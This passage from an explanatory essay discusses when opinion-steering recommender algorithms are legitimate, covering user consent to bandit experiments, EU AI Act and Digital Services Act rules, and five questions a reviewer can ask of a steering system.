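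Relying on people's earlier preferences has the opposite fault, because it would rule out talking anyone out of a mistake. Suppose someone refuses a vaccine because of a false rumour that it causes infertility, then reads the evidence and changes their mind. They haven't been wronged, even if they would have objected in advance to an app designed to convince them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues include both standards among their eight objectives and also conclude that neither works in general.

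A more promising test considers the method as well as the result. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to Preference Manipulation in Recommender Systems Require Knowledge of Meta-Preferences*, argue that a system has to take account of people's preferences about their own preferences. Before the vaccination campaign, a hesitant reader might well agree to be persuaded by good evidence, and stand by this afterwards, but few people would ask to be shown the picture that frightens them most. The agency's campaign could therefore pass or fail this test depending on which posts changed people's opinions.

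A party that wins people over with arguments could pass the test in the same way. But even unanimous approval from the converts doesn't settle the matter, because an election decides who governs everyone, including people who have never opened the app. Vaccination also affects other people, mostly by protecting them. A test based only on the converts' approval misses both effects. Successful steering gives the party power over people it didn't steer, which is a clear reason to treat it more strictly than the agency.

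It is partly true that nobody knows what people would endorse. An operator who can change opinions about a party can also change opinions about being influenced, but a reviewer can avoid this problem by asking people whom the campaign hasn't reached. If the app keeps a random group of users outside the campaign, the reviewer can tell them what the system does and how opinions have moved, and ask whether they would accept it for themselves. The campaign can't have shaped their answers. These users have to judge an opinion they haven't yet held, but patients who consent to an operation also judge a state they haven't experienced.

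Elster's work suggests also checking whether a changed preference survives when people return to their old circumstances, as it should if they learned something rather than merely got used to it. The X experiment shows how easily this check could mislead. Switching the algorithm off didn't restore the old circumstances, because the newly followed accounts stayed in place.

### Consent to being experimented on

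Even when a campaign has a good target, some users get worse recommendations while the algorithm learns what works. In an evenly split restaurant town, random recommendations please 52.5% of visitors and the serving policy pleases 75%. A guide that explores by giving 100 visitors random recommendations therefore causes about 22 more bad dinners than the serving policy would.

Doctors impose similar burdens on patients in a clinical trial, but they ask for consent and can say that the results will help later patients. In the restaurant town, the owner could make a similar claim, because the best steering policy there happens to be the serving policy, and later visitors gain from what the guide has learned. In population C, random recommendations please 40% of visitors, while the policy that the guide learns from them pleases 30% in an evenly split town and 17% in the long run. The visitors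 who take part in the experiment are therefore helping the guide learn a policy that makes later visitors worse off.

People disagree about whether an operator needs consent for each experiment. In 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported that they had changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 Facebook users' feeds, relying on the terms of use as consent. The journal later added a statement of concern about this. But Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would object to neither policy. That seems inconsistent, because if the agency may send everyone reminder A or everyone reminder B, it is hard to see why it may not send each to half of its readers to find out which is better.

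The argument holds for two harmless reminders with a known purpose, but not for the party's campaign, where readers would probably object to the purpose much more than to the random assignment. Consent to steering therefore has to cover the operator's goal. Agreement to "testing to improve our service" would not cover an attempt to change one's vote.

Three features of steering algorithms make consent harder to obtain than in a clinical trial. Thompson sampling has no separate trial period, so there is no date on which the experiment ends and consent lapses. The experiment can also affect people who refuse to take part, because one user's reaction can shift the balance of opinion in the whole population in both urn models, and a change of opinion can spread through friends in social networks. Finally, the operator controls how consent is requested, and could use a bandit to find the consent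 screen that gets the most people to click "agree". Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation makes consent invalid, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so there is good reason to doubt that those clicks are valid consent.

### Where EU law draws the line

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three further conditions hold:

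1. The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
2. It causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
3. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published the same month, aren't binding, but they help with the first step. They describe manipulative techniques as ones that undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or vulnerabilities, and they treat open persuasion that respects autonomy as lawful. Under the guidelines, the ban can also cover a system that has learned to manipulate without anyone intending it, whereas Susser and colleagues require an intention to hide.

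The party's campaign plausibly uses a manipulative technique and impairs informed decisions, because its software searches for whatever moves each type of reader and conceals the sponsor. It is less clear that the campaign causes the kind of harm the ban requires. The Act's preamble refers in particular to serious effects on physical or psychological health or on financial interests, and voting for a different party is not obviously a harm of that kind. The ban therefore probably doesn't cover the campaign, unless the campaign spreads something dangerous in itself, such as incitement to violence. None of the four philosophical positions makes wrongness depend on harm in this way.

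Other parts of EU law fit the case better. The AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence how people vote. This brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, but those duties did not yet apply in late 2026. A separate regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires ads to carry a label naming the sponsor, allows online targeting with personal data only if people have explicitly consented to that use, and prohibits profiling based on political opinions.

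That last rule removes a central part of the model, because in a political campaign a user's type is their political opinion. The party would have to rank posts the same way for supporters and opponents. This would weaken steering but not end it, as with hidden types in the restaurant town.

The Digital Services Act governs the app itself:

| Duty | Which platforms | What it means for the party's campaign |
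|---|---|---|
| Explain the main criteria of the recommender, and any options for changing them, in the terms and conditions (Article 27) | All except small firms | The app has to disclose that support for a sponsor affects the ranking |
| Don't design the interface so that it deceives or manipulates users (Article 25) | All except small firms | The app can't hide the off switch or wear users down with repeated requests |
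| Mark paid content and say who is behind it (Article 26) | All except small firms | Posts promoted for the party probably need a label |
| Offer a version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling (Article 38) | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Doesn't apply to an app with a million users |
| Assess and reduce risks to elections, public debate and public health (Articles 34 and 35) | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Doesn't apply to an app with a million users |

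These duties are close to Thaler and Sunstein's conditions in that they concern openness and exit and leave the purpose mostly to the operator. They are also weakest where the steering model fits best, as with a guide to one town's restaurants. Such a guide is probably a small firm, and nobody else pays its owner to steer. Even the AI Act might not cover it, because the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. Once the owner knows the response rates, the best policy is a two-line rule that a person could write.

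The owner of the news app could exploit a similar gap by favouring a party out of conviction, without being paid. The rules on paid content then apply less clearly, and readers depend mainly on a sentence in the terms and conditions, which few will read.

### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who has to approve or reject a steering system can start with five questions. The objective function answers none of them.

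1. **Who chose the target?** Ask who gains if it wins, and whether the people who chose it answer to the users in any way. It helps to ask whether the operator would accept the same system with the rival as the target. A health agency can explain why it would not, by pointing to evidence about the disease. A party can only say that it prefers itself.

2. **Do users know?** Reading the privacy notice won't settle this. Ask a sample of users what they think the system is trying to achieve, and compare their answers with the objective. Then check whether the system ever hides its target, since users who know the aim will misunderstand what they see if it does.

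3. **Can they leave?** The choice should come before the campaign starts, and refusing should not cost people the rest of the service. Ask also what continues after they leave, such as followed accounts or the influence of friends who stayed.

4. **What do they lose?** Compare satisfaction under steering with satisfaction under the serving policy, separately for each type of user. In population B, for example, the average hides a loss for the visitors who still prefer restaurant 2. Include the people who met the system while it was still exploring.

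5. **Can it be undone?** Ask for an estimate of how long opinion would take to recover, and for a rule about who can stop the campaign. Suppose the guide in population C steers 1,000 visitors, starting from ten balls evenly split, and then switches to serving. If influence is constant, half of the excess support for restaurant 1 is gone after about nine more visitors. If influence decreases, it takes about 1,400. An operator who can't say which of these is closer to the truth doesn't yet know whether the campaign is reversible, and should begin with a small group.
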